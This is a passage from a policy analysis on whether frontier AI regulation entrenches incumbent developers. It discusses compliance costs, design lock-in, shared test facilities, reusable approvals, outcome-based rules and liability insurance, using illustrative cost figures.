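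Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025 and said that the state laws it encouraged were hurting start-ups. Both had some stake in the argument, since Meta was publishing open-weight models and Sacks had been a venture capitalist.

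The device and privacy studies make the economic part of this argument plausible, but the companies' motives are harder to establish. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024. A company that expected strict rules to protect it from competitors would have had a reason to support SB 1047. A company that opposes one bill may still try to shape another. However, the laws that passed are also hard to explain as protection for incumbents, because they place most of their duties on the largest developers.

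Other researchers think compliance costs are too small to matter much. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they already spend. On this view, the cost of computing keeps newcomers out, and assurance adds little to that cost.

GPT-4 provides a rough check of the argument. Belfield puts its training at 2 × 10^25 operations, and the earlier estimate of its cost was $40 million. At the same price per operation, a model that reached California's limit of 10^26 would cost $200 million to train. Assurance costing $10 million would add 5% to that, and $50 million would add 25%. Computing has become cheaper since GPT-4, so training would now cost less and both percentages would be higher. The argument therefore works well for rules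 that mainly require testing and disclosure, as today's do, but less well for rules that require much stronger evidence before release.

The argument that assurance adds little to the cost of a frontier model depends on these models continuing to need huge training runs. Belfield says the case for regulating by compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and Kaplan's figures suggest that they have. If a smaller company can train a leading model for $50 million, a $50 million assurance bill doubles the cost of that model.

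A third group of researchers argues that regulation can help newcomers. According to Rogers, Carpenter and colleagues hold that product approval builds demand and encourages firms to enter, because buyers trust approved products. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the EU and the United States and found patterns consistent with buyers learning valuable information from the stricter US testing. They also point out that testing makes entry slower and more expensive, so regulators have to balance the value of that information against the added cost and delay.

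A shared assessment could help a newcomer considerably. Suppose 200 cautious customers would each spend $500,000 checking an unfamiliar AI supplier, for a total of $100 million. A single $50 million assessment that they all trusted would cost half as much, and customers who would otherwise have bought from a famous company might consider the newcomer. With fewer than 100 customers, separate checks would be cheaper. Customers would also have to believe the assessment covered the failures they cared about, which is doubtful for frontier models while the tests are so unsettled.

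Clear rules can also reduce uncertainty. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* argues this but acknowledges that small technology firms lost more profit than large ones after GDPR. Stern's finding that approvals became faster when the FDA gave guidance on what it wanted supports the argument.

### Entrenching a design

Rules can entrench a design without entrenching the companies that first sold it. If a regulator publishes detailed tests for today's language models, a newcomer that builds the same kind of model can follow them. A developer with a different kind of system has to persuade the regulator that some other evidence is good enough, as the pioneers in Stern's study did. These invented assurance costs, in millions of dollars, show the difference:

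| Developer | Dominant design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced firm | 20 | 60 |
| Newcomer, before tests are published | 35 | 80 |
| Newcomer, after tests are published | 22 | 80 |

Publishing the tests reduces the newcomer's disadvantage on the dominant design from $15 million to $2 million, but it raises the extra cost of choosing the new design from $45 million to $58 million. More companies can enter the market, but they have a stronger reason to build the dominant design.

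Existing rules favour familiar designs in other industries, as the 510(k) procedure for medical devices and the certification of the 737 MAX show. ED-324 will similarly favour fixed, supervised networks, because other kinds of learned component will still have no standard.

A proposal for frontier AI could have a similar effect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks to basing limits on loss.

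The proposal is voluntary, and both companies build the kind of model it measures. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. If regulators adopted pretraining loss as a measure, a system that gained most of its abilities through reinforcement learning might look less capable than it was. A system that had never trained on text would have no comparable figure. Regulators might then exempt it by accident or reject it, and neither decision would reflect how dangerous it was.

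Safety sometimes justifies a rule that favours one design, such as a requirement for extra evidence about models that reason without text. It is harder to justify a rule that excludes a design only because nobody has written a test for it.

### Ways to lower the barrier

Shared test facilities would let developers split some of their fixed costs. If a laboratory with biologists, secure computers and testers cost $30 million a year, ten developers could share it for $3 million each. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) proposes joint testing, common standards and shared computing for safety work, and says shared computing would support smaller developers.

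Cooperation between competitors also creates legal risks. An agreement to pause development could look like an agreement to restrict output, and joint tests could reveal commercially sensitive plans. Felstead therefore recommends legal protection for safety work that serves the public. If the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, controlled a test laboratory that everyone had to use, they could choose methods that suited their own models. The forum had six members when Felstead wrote: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A public laboratory would avoid this conflict of interest, though it would still need the developers' cooperation.

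Reusable approvals would help firms that adapt models. An assessor could examine the original model once, and each adapter would then supply evidence only about its changes. If the 200 adapters in the earlier example each paid $200,000 for such a check, the total cost, including the original $20 million assessment, would fall from $4 billion to $60 million. This works only if the original developer shares its evidence and the changes have limited effects. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the adapter does not intend it to, so every adapter would probably have to repeat some of the misuse tests.

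A regulator can get a similar benefit by publishing what it has accepted from earlier applicants. Stern's finding about published guidelines suggests that this can speed up later approvals. But the pioneer pays for evidence that its competitors can then use, so every developer has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. The regulator could offset this by reducing the pioneer's fees or paying for part of its tests.

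Outcome-based rules set the result a developer must achieve and leave the method open, so they do less to entrench a design. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from a European think tank, recommends broader principles supported by guidance that acts as a "genuine safe harbour". A firm could follow the guidance and know that it had complied, or choose another method. Without guidance, broad principles can favour companies with large legal departments. In the survey of German app developers, 36% said that not knowing GDPR's details was a difficulty. The regulator must also be able to check the outcome, which is difficult when the worst failures are too rare to appear in tests.

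Assurance requirements that reward documents instead of results can protect established firms without making anyone much safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a seller that must meet a visible standard, such as publishing certain reports, and then decides how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers who have built their business around the product find it hard to leave, so they gain little from monitoring the product, and the seller has less reason to fix problems.

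In the researchers' worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the seller does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the seller reduces it only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights lowers it to zero. The researchers chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to predict what would happen in a real market. The model suggests that easier switching could help both safety and competition, because newcomers can more easily win customers who are free to leave.

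Insurance could make the cost depend more on risk than on size. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year. A company with $100 million in assets can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is just $10,000 a year, and it has much too little reason to prevent the accident. An insurer that covered the full damage would have to charge at least $1 million a year, but could charge less if the company made the accident less likely.

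For this reason, Rogers suggests requiring medical device firms below a certain size to carry liability cover, which is nearly the opposite of exempting small AI developers. A similar rule for AI would let a small firm with a low-risk model enter the market cheaply but make one with a dangerous model pay for the risk. For frontier AI, Trout instead suggests an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks and met through a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the few large developers it covers.

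A mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers would have reason to monitor its members, since they would all pay for one member's accident. But it could entrench them. If the law required cover and only the mutual sold it, its members would decide whether a new competitor could operate and how much it paid for cover. A regulator could limit that power by requiring the mutual to accept any developer that met published conditions. Premiums would still be hard to set, because insurers usually base them on past claims and there have been no catastrophic AI accidents.
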